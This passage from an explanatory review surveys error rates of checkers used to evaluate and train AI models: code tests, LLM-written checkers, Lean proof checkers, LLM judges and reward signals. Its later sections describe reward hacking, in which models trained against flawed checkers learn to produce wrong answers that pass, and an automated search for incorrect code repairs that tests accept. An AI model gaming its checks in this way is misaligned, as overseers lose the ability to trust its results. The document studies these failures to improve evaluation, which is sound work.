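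A deliberate search finds more gaps in the tests. In *Auditing reward hackability in code RL training environments* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Rajan used an automated attacker to look for incorrect repairs that would still pass. The attacker succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified (18.4% with a single attempt) and on at least a quarter of tasks in R2E-Gym, a training collection. These figures are the shares of tasks where an attacker could find a gap, and the share of ordinary wrong repairs that the tests accept could be much lower.

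Audits of coding benchmarks have mostly found the opposite fault, in which tests reject correct code. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the benchmark was contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. According to Useful Machines, a website that restates the results, 59.4% of these had material faults in the tests or the task description, and some tests rejected working solutions.

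That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share of faulty tasks among the other 362 may be quite different. An audit that starts from failures will also find tests that are too strict but miss tests that are too lenient, which are among the tasks the model passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by CAIS, an AI safety non-profit. Later in the year OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left them too strict, too vague or misleading. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of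 SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* identifies overly strict hidden tests as the most common fault, although the company is promoting its own grading method.

A separate audit, described in the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. Some tests pass only if a class has the exact name the original developer gave it, so a model that writes working code still fails unless it guesses the name or remembers it from training.

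One test suite can have both kinds of error because they have different causes. Tests written for a real project check the developer's own repair. They may depend on how the developer wrote that repair, yet leave out inputs that a different repair would get wrong. The Decoder also mentions models that had copied solutions from a project's history of changes. Such a copy passes the tests because it works, but it is little evidence of the model's ability to program.

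### When a language model writes the checker

Developers increasingly ask language models to write the tests as well as the programs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and software environment for 222 tasks and asked them to write programs that would check any proposed solution. The tasks covered calls to software tools, changes to an app's or a customer's records, and code repairs. The study then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

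Checkers written by the 19 models rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones. The main score is Youden's J multiplied by 100, and a crash or missing verdict counts as an error. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with a J of 0.62. Its checkers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. In records for nine of the models, such checkers produced 87.9–96.0% of the false rejections. In a separate batch that GPT-6 Astra wrote under four settings, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers in each setting rejected everything. Such a checker has a false acceptance rate of zero because it rejects every cheating attempt. On tasks that involve stored records, checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the cheating attempts but only 23% of the valid solutions.

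In one banking task, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query for looking up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them all. The model had tested the checker on a solution without the query, but even that test failed because the model had used up its allowance of trial runs.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers, all written by GPT-6 Astra. For eight, no valid solution had passed during testing. For the other eight, the model had tried only solutions that fitted its mistaken assumptions. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split may not be typical.

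Executable checks can have much lower error rates. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blinded human audit of checks for command-line scientific tasks. The checker accepted two of 100 invalid results and rejected two of 100 valid ones. With samples of that size, either true error rate could be as high as 7%. The mistakes involved numerical tolerances and geometrically equivalent shapes.

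### Proof checkers

A proof checker is sound if it accepts only proofs that establish the formal statement. Lean's kernel does not check faithfulness, which is whether that statement matches the original problem.

None of the studies here reports how often the kernel accepts invalid proofs. The known failures come from the software around it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the "apply?" bug in older versions of Lean appeared in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Another weak point is "native_decide", a command that settles a claim by running compiled code. Anyone who allows it has to trust the whole compiler as well as the small kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

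Developers therefore add rules about which commands and assumptions a proof may use, but the program that enforces those rules can also make mistakes. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested such a program on 15 cases, some legitimate and others attempts to cheat. The program rejected one legitimate form and missed one trick, in which a proof used Lean's notation feature to redefine a term. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The paper also reports accepted proofs that were nearly identical to reference proofs the model was not supposed to see. The kernel does not reject such proofs, because they are valid.

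Proof checkers can also reject valid proofs. Lean and its mathematical library change quickly, so a file written for one version may not compile a few months later.

Formal statements that don't match the original claim or problem cause more trouble. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Similarly, the formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than he intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof.

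To find such faults, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings about issues such as possible division by zero. Many are repeats, because several versions contain the same problems, and others are false alarms. On one benchmark, a language-model filter dismissed 35% of the warnings, none of which was a confirmed fault. Stronger evidence comes from the 398 findings for which a program could prove that something was wrong. Half of these came from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files contained assumptions or unfinished proofs that a prover could cite as established facts.

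Such faults can raise or lower a score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could produce a plausible score by accident.

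In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tried to catch unfaithful statements by combining language-model review with two mechanical checks. The numerical check tests whether the stated relation holds at sampled points. The vacuity check replaces the conclusion of a finished proof with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because its assumptions contradict each other.

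Each check caught an error that every language-model judge in the study had missed. One statement implied that a single constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for all z between 0 and 1. At z = 0.001, C would have to be at least 1,000, and the required value grows without limit as z approaches zero. The Lean version translated the original claim faithfully, but the claim was false. The other statement listed the zeros of a function in order of their real parts, while the source had ordered them by absolute value. No list of all the zeros can be in the order the statement assumed, so the proof established nothing.

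Mei and Douglas report the share of accepted statements that were wrong, which was 1.9–9.2% for their method. Their counts also give the two error rates, here next to those of GPT-5.5 as the only judge:

| Dataset | Combined checks: false acceptance | Combined checks: false rejection | GPT-5.5 alone: false acceptance | GPT-5.5 alone: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 1.7% | 45.1% | 9.7% | 17.6% |
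| Graduate mathematics | 2.8% | 38.4% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 6.9% | 14.7% | 12.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method lets far fewer errors through, but it rejects so many correct statements that GPT-5.5 alone has a higher J on the first two datasets and about the same J on the third. The combined method may still be better for a permanent library of theorems, where a false entry can mislead everyone who builds on it.

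The labels are also doubtful. Experts reviewed the graduate-level statements that were labelled correct in the dataset but rejected by the combined method. They found that 18 were mistranslated, 43 had errors in the original mathematics and 35 were false alarms. Whether the 43 count as false rejections depends on whether the method was supposed to judge the translation or the mathematics. The experts did not review the accepted statements in this way, so any errors that the labels and the method both missed remain in the data.

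### Which errors are cheap to fix?

Formatting errors in matchers are easy to fix. A few lines of code can remove trailing full stops and line breaks, and comparing whole numbers exactly would stop the cascade from accepting 10,001 for 10,000. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that first compares the parsed answer with the reference as strings, and only then calls Math-Verify's own comparison. It also puts the reference inside a "boxed" command, because parsing it without one can alter the expression. A team can find many such faults without human labels by running a matcher on its own reference answers and on equivalent rewrites of them, as Xin did. Fixed rules work less well when equivalence depends on the question, as with 45° and π/4, and some developers pass those cases to a language-model judge.

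Some faults in test suites are just as simple. Yin and colleagues had to drop 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In SWE-bench, a report with no tests could earn full marks. Submitting a known correct solution and an empty one to every checker would expose many errors of this sort, as well as most checkers that reject everything. Yin and colleagues also suggest trying several different valid solutions, though they have not measured how much this helps.

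Gaps in what a suite tests are harder to close. When Rajan had language models write extra tests to block wrong repairs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend several easy precautions for Lean benchmarks. Benchmark files should state each unsolved problem with the keyword "proof_wanted", so that a prover can't cite the problem as a known fact. Developers should also forbid added axioms, name the exact version of Lean, and turn off the feature that silently fills in undeclared variables, since it can hide typos.

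None of these precautions shows whether a statement means what its author intended. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches between the original and the Lean version, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so an expert would have to check about four warnings to find each real mismatch.

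## How often do language-model judges and trained classifiers give the wrong verdict?

Published false acceptance rates for language-model judges and trained classifiers range from 2% to over 75%, and false rejection rates from 0.1% to about 40%. The rates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because of the task, the threshold and, often, how researchers picked the test items.

### How each kind reaches a verdict

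A language-model judge writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every candidate token. The verdict is one of these tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 55% and "no" 45%, an ordinary judge will normally print "yes", just as it would if "yes" had a probability of 99%. A developer can also have the model write out its reasoning first, so that the verdict depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt.

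With a trained classifier, the developer has to choose a threshold. Suppose the classifier's score is a reliable estimate of the probability that the output is right. The threshold that does the least harm on average is then

threshold = harm of a false acceptance / (harm of a false acceptance + harm of a false rejection)

If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the checker should accept only outputs that score above 0.9. Raw scores are often poor estimates of probability, so a team may need to choose the threshold using labelled examples. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so its developer has to reword the prompt.

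Some checkers fall between language-model judges and trained classifiers. They are language models trained further to check answers, but they still read a prompt and write a label. CompassVerifier, for example, is a family of such models.

### With and without a reference answer

A judge that has a reference answer only needs to decide whether two answers are equivalent. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer written by language models. At least two people labelled every answer. A second, harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five language models had split three to two.

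| Checker | Accuracy, ordinary set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (answer matcher) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

Half of the ordinary answers are correct, so a checker's two error rates add up to twice its overall error rate. The sum is 13.7% for GPT-4o, which gives a J of 0.86, and 8.3% for gpt-oss-120b, which gives a J of 0.92.

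The hard set is less balanced than the ordinary one, with 709 wrong answers out of 1,000. A program that rejected every answer would be 70.9% accurate, and GPT-4o is only slightly more accurate than that. The imbalance probably also explains why Math-Verify, which tends to reject too many answers, does better on the hard set.

Llama's score is also low because it was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the hard set. At least two of the five were wrong on every item, so their average accuracy could not be much above 60%, however good they were in general. The other checkers in the table played no part in that selection, so their losses are better evidence that the items are difficult.

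Special training helped most on these items. CompassVerifier-3B, a very small model, lost about five points, while GPT-4o lost about 20. Much of the larger CompassVerifier-32B's advantage over GPT-4o came from multiple-choice questions, which make up 43% of the hard set. It judged 95.6% of those correctly, against 75.4% for GPT-4o. Math-Verify did better than both on numerical answers, judging 84.5% correctly. Gupta and Joshi also mention a comparison in which specialised checkers were more accurate than general models but missed valid variants of an answer.

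Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out whether the solution is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports on a checker that seems to have worked this way, since the paper describes the checker's input as the problem and the model's solution. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones.

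Gupta and Joshi repeat these results as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, but both percentages are shares of all 500 answers. The 81 false negatives were right answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and the false acceptance rate was at least 168/419, or 40%. The 168 false positives were wrong answers, so at most 332 were right, and the false rejection rate was at least 81/332, or 24%. Elsewhere in the paper, the model that wrote the answers solves 52% of these problems. If 52% of the 500 answers were right, the false acceptance and false rejection rates would be about 70% and 31%.

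The checker gave the correct verdict on 251 of the 500 answers, about as often as a coin toss would. Its J was at most 0.04, whatever the split between right and wrong answers. On the same problems, the paper's answer matcher accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones.

The appendix with these counts identifies the checker only as an "LLM verifier". The language-model checker in the main experiments is TinyV, which has just 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might have done far better. The gap between this result and VerifyBench does not measure the value of a reference answer, because the two tests used different checkers and different problems.

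Gupta and Joshi describe another checker that works without reference answers, whose mistakes depended heavily on problem difficulty. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so an average over all four quarters would describe neither group well.

### Checking against a rubric

Many tasks have no single right answer. A user might ask for a product description that is under 100 words, sounds formal and lists the features before the price. Developers split such a request into separate criteria and have a judge decide whether the output meets each one.

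*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges make these decisions. Four language models first judged whole checklists, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time. Cases on which they now agreed became the benchmark's easy part (2,034 items). For the rest, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The cases on which these two agreed became the hard part (1,452 items).

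On the hard part, the 12 judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% (J = 0.11) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% (J = 0.70) for o3. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge for this kind of benchmark, scored 55.97%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.28%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.04%. The four judges tested on both parts scored 14 to 28 points lower on the hard part than on the easy one.

The top of this ranking is uncertain because o3 helped write the labels it was tested on. People who labelled a random sample of 160 items agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85% of them. A judge that always agreed with those people would therefore score about 85%, and the best judges may already have reached the limit of what the labels can measure. The scores also come only from cases on which four capable models disagreed, so the same judges should make fewer mistakes on everyday criteria.

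Balanced accuracy doesn't show which of the two errors a judge makes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured both. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and included a random subset of those claims in each answer. When he left a claim out, he usually replaced it with a sentence on the same topic that stated something else. He therefore knew the correct verdict for every claim without human labelling.

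Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent (95% interval 5.5–15.5%) and rejected 0.1% of those that were present (95% interval 0.0–0.3%). Overall, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

Mistakes on single claims can change the result for a whole answer. When an answer needed at least six of the ten claims to pass, the judge gave the wrong result for 10% of the answers, about twice its error rate on single claims. Almost all its mistakes favored the answer, so it passed answers that should have failed.

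A reliability coefficient, a statistic from educational testing, can be calculated from a judge's verdicts without labels, but it cannot replace error rates measured against labels. Zhu calculated a common one, KR-20, and got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad.

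### Do judges lean towards accepting?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that checkers built on language models lean towards accepting outputs, though not always. Claude Haiku 4.5 leans this way, as do most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback. Some judges accept answers with no content.

Yan and colleagues add a weaker argument. Most of the answers on which their five models disagreed were wrong, and they concluded that larger models tend to accept wrong answers. But if most answers in the pool they drew from were wrong, most disagreements would be about wrong answers even among judges with no bias toward accepting or rejecting.

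The clearest counterexample in Gupta and Joshi's review is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Researchers had made the wrong answers by corrupting right ones, which could explain the low false acceptance rate but not why the model rejected so many right answers. The balance between the two rates also depends on the score threshold for accepting an answer.

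In Mei and Douglas's study of Lean translations, GPT-5.5, used as a prompted judge, also rejected correct statements more often than it accepted incorrect ones on two of three datasets.

| Checker and task | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, claims in short science answers | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Lean statements about special functions | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics answers with planted errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
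| Unnamed checker, MATH-500 | at least 40% | at least 24% |

Judges often lean towards acceptance, but this bias is not inherent in the method. A team that assumes its judge is too lenient and makes the prompt stricter could make the verdicts less accurate if the judge already rejects too much.

### The kind of error matters

A judge that is accurate on one type of criterion may be inaccurate on another. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o had its lowest accuracy, 61.3%, on criteria about the order of items, while gpt-oss-120b had its highest, 94.7%, on the same criteria. The model o3-mini scored 89.3% on those criteria but only 72.4% when judging whether a response had completed the task. Pan and colleagues suggest using fixed rules to check format.

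The detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that fixed rules have the opposite weakness. It used three rules to look for figures and claims in summaries of company reports that the reports did not support. The first searched for amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". The second searched for large amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", and compared them with the source. The third searched for wording that implies a quantity, such as "revenue increased".

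Li and Liu ran the checker on summaries that Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model, wrote of 80 artificial reports containing no absolute amounts. The two rules for amounts flagged nothing, but the rule for implied claims flagged 33 of the 80 summaries. Li and Liu attribute this mainly to faithful paraphrase. For instance, when a report said that something "remained stable" and the summary repeated it, the rule flagged the phrase even though the report supported it. After inspecting a random sample of the flagged summaries, they judged the true rate of unsupported implied claims to be near zero. If every summary was faithful, the rule's false rejection rate was 41%.

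The currency rule failed in a similar way on real company filings that did contain amounts. It flagged 14 of Mistral's 40 summaries, although Li and Liu say the flagged summaries had copied the figures correctly.

Such false alarms can reverse a comparison between models. Li and Liu also tested a version of Mistral that they had trained further on financial text. It put a currency amount into its summary of every one of the 80 artificial reports, although none contained an amount to copy. Yet the rule for implied claims flagged only 3.8% of this version's summaries across all 240 test reports, compared with 17.9% of the original's, so anyone relying on that rule alone would have picked the model that invents figures.

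A language-model judge that compared the meaning of the summary with the source would probably remove many of these false alarms. But in Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did a similar job and accepted one in ten absent claims.

### What reduces the errors

Pan and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt. One has the judge write its reasoning before the verdict, and the other has it judge one criterion per call instead of the whole checklist at once. They tried all four combinations on a sample from both parts of their benchmark.

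| Method | GPT-4.1, balanced accuracy | Qwen 2.5 32B, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, reasoning first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion per call, no reasoning | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion per call, reasoning first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Together, the changes added 19 points for GPT-4.1 and 16 for Qwen. The benefit of splitting the checklist is probably smaller in everyday use. An item entered this benchmark only if four models had disagreed about it while reading a whole checklist, so the sample includes only cases where that method had already produced conflicting verdicts. The labels also came from models that judged one criterion at a time and gave reasons.

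The same changes brought judges' scores closer together on a separate benchmark, CFBench, where three judges scored the same set of responses from one model. When the judges read whole checklists and gave no reasoning, their scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). With both changes, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate, but it makes a published score depend less on the choice of judge. The changes require a separate call for every criterion and more generated text in each call.

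Another option is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge gets a particular output wrong with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs is wrong with probability q²(3 − 2q). This is about 22% when q is 30%, and about 78% when q is 70%. Majority voting therefore reduces errors on outputs the judge usually gets right but increases them on outputs it usually gets wrong. Agreement between runs shows only that a judge is consistent, so Zhu warns against using it to test whether the judge's decisions depend on the wording of its instructions.

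Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine repeated judging and split criteria with a finer score. An ordinary judge asked for a mark out of five prints one number and discards the probabilities it gave to the other marks. Their method averages the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one program a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another program 90% and 10%. If it prints the likeliest mark, both programs get a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 4.1. A continuous score also gives the developer a threshold to adjust, as with a trained classifier.

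Kwok and colleagues report that finer-grained scores separate good solutions from bad ones more clearly, and that judging repeatedly and splitting up the criteria each improve accuracy further. They do not say by how much in their abstract. They give final scores of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but these are not error rates for the checker. Their method can pick the best of several candidate solutions, and a score obtained that way also depends on how good the candidates are.

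Disagreement between judges can also show which cases need a closer look. Pan and colleagues had people label 506 cases on which judges had disagreed. Four selected models were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous on one of these cases. When they were divided, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, and the best single judge, o3, was right 79.9% of the time. Having two stronger models read the others' reasons raised accuracy to 85.4%, but this procedure keeps only the verdicts on which those two models agree, so some cases remain undecided.

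A clearer rubric alone may fix some errors. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes. He recommends reporting both error rates for each line so a team can see which lines to rewrite.

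## Do error rates hold when the checked model improves or is trained against the checker?

Error rates often don't hold when the checked model improves or is trained against the checker. A false acceptance rate from a fixed test set shows only how often the checker accepted the mistakes in that set, and a better model makes different mistakes. A model trained on the checker's verdicts may learn to make mistakes the checker misses.

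### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model judge the answers of all 15 without seeing reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed this pattern. They recognised right answers slightly better when a stronger model had written them.

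Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong answer reads much like a right one. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface-level errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger models.

Judges probably do not struggle with strong models' errors just because those models fail only on the hardest problems. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and judges did not catch consistently fewer wrong answers on harder problems. Difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own solution may be wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake.

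Suppose the weaker model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the stronger one gets 20 wrong. At the false acceptance rates above, the judge would accept 16 of the weaker model's errors and about 17 of the stronger model's. The stronger model is still the better choice because more of its answers are right, but checking them with the judge adds little.

When strong models wrote the answers, using GPT-4o as the judge improved the results barely more than using the small Qwen2.5-7B. Judges helped far more when weaker models wrote the answers. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

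These models are now several generations old, and the study compares different models, not one model as it improves. The judges also worked without reference answers. An answer matcher compares only the final answer with the reference, so well-written reasoning does not affect it. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat it as a hypothesis that checkers with a reference get worse in the same way.

### Drawing more answers

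Developers often let a model attempt a problem several times and return an answer that the checker accepts. The earlier formula for errors among accepted outputs gives the chance that this answer is right. If the model is right 10% of the time, and the checker rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. The first accepted answer therefore has a 95/140, or 68%, chance of being right. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same checker accepts 855 right answers and five wrong ones, so the first accepted answer has a 99% chance of being right.

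The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but they don't improve the quality of what it accepts. For the model that is right 10% of the time, the chance of returning a right answer is:

| Attempts allowed | Checker with 5% error rates | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 36% | 41% |
| 10 | 53% | 65% |
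| 20 | 65% | 88% |
| 50 | 68% | 99% |

With five attempts, the two checkers look similar. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a general bound, under which false acceptances reduce the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the false acceptance rate. False acceptances therefore matter little in a small trial, and a developer who tests with five attempts could easily expect fifty to help much more than they do.

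An average accuracy can also make the ceiling look too high. Suppose the model solves half the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half, which again averages 10%. If it keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, it is right on 83% of the first half. Every accepted answer on the second half is wrong, so its overall accuracy is 41%, not 68%. Limiting the attempts and returning no answer when they run out would avoid some of these errors.

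A checker that gives a score lets the developer set a stricter threshold, which raises the ceiling if false acceptances fall faster than correct ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this can go. Let k be the number of times likelier the checker is to accept a right answer than a wrong one when the threshold is extremely strict. If the model solves a given problem with probability t, accuracy on that problem approaches this limit as the threshold rises:

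kt / (kt + 1 − t)

If t is 10%, the limit is 36% for k = 5, 68% for k = 19 and 92% for k = 100. Accuracy can reach 100% only if some right answers score higher than every wrong one. If the highest-scoring answer is picked from a fixed number of attempts, accuracy tends to the same limit when that number grows.

The ratio k depends on the few wrong answers with the highest scores, and a test at an ordinary threshold gives little information about them. Dorner and colleagues proved that results from few attempts are usually compatible both with no further improvement and with eventual perfection. In their experiments, checkers that did equally well on a school mathematics question with few attempts reached very different accuracies with many.

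### When the checker's verdict is the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an accepted answer earns a reward of one and a rejected answer earns zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training procedure, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group of answers to the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

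Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance a of earning the reward and every right answer the same chance r of missing it. A right answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is 1 − a − r, which is Youden's J. The group average is the pass rate, a + tJ. Subtracting it gives

right answers: (1 − t)J

wrong answers: −tJ

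With a perfect checker these would be 1 − t and −t. Before division by the standard deviation, the only effect of random errors on the average learning signal is therefore to multiply it by J. If half the answers are right, a checker with a = 0.2 and r = 0.1 gives right answers +0.35 on average instead of +0.5, and wrong ones −0.35 instead of −0.5.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the share of wrong answers, w, during training:

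rate of change of w = −ηJw²(1 − w)² / σ

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether errors grow or shrink. Errors die out if J is positive, show no systematic change if it is zero, and replace correct answers if it is negative. A J of 0.5 should make training take roughly twice as long but lead to the same final accuracy. Under this equation, a model that is never right can't start learning, because the rate of change is zero when w is 1.

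Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
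| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change follows the sign of J, as predicted. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly fast for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model's answers grew past the length limit and so received no reward even when they were right, which lowered J further.

The claim that noisy training ends at the same accuracy is untested, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. In theory, the claim also fails for a common variant that adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so running it longer doesn't close the gap.

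The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. The division by σ can explain this. When only 12.8% of answers are right, a checker with no false acceptances gives few rewards, so σ is small and the formula gives a signal more than twice as strong as with the checker that has no false rejections. Late in training, the checker with no false rejections does better under the equation, so a longer run might reverse the order. Rad and colleagues cite these late-training rates as support for their result, although the rates are evidence against it.

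Gupta and Joshi describe a similar test by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, giving an overall J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped. The theory predicts slower learning at that rate, where J is 0.4, so it does not account for everything that affects the outcome.

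### Errors the model can learn to produce

If a checker's errors are random, every wrong answer has the same small expected reward, so the model gains nothing by switching from one wrong answer to another. Real checkers usually repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer, so some wrong answers earn the full reward every time and others never do.

Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer with a certain irrelevant feature, which 2% of wrong answers have at first. Its J starts at 0.98. But training against the checker rewards a wrong answer with the feature as much as a right one. If training spreads the feature to every answer, the false acceptance rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero.

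Dorner and colleagues' analysis points to the same problem. They proved that as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks, the best policy under a fixed scoring rule approaches the model's original answers with the rejected ones removed. In the earlier example with 68% accuracy, a checker with fixed errors would still leave 32% of answers wrong. If the errors were random but occurred at the same rates, Rad and colleagues' equation would lead to 100% accuracy.

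*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested such errors on sums of decimal numbers, where an exact checker is available. The researchers added one kind of error at a time to the checker and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. With the exact checker, the models improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%.

Moderate random errors and consistent false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker at first rejected nearly all right answers because of the language they were written in. Both models found ways around the rule and kept improving. A model that learns to avoid false rejections still needs a right answer to pass, but a false acceptance lets a wrong answer pass.

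When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and the model stopped improving. Halving the range of accepted near misses, by allowing only answers that were too high or only those that were too low, reduced the initial false acceptance rate but made the final result worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

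Other checkers accepted any answer with a particular surface feature. Gupta and Joshi report that one feature reduced final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while another left it at 64.3%. The models had learned the whole approach that went with the feature, not just the feature. Accuracy collapsed when that approach was common at the start and usually led to wrong answers, but levelled off when it was common and usually led to right ones. An approach that was rare and unhelpful tended to disappear. Neither the initial error rates nor J could distinguish these cases.

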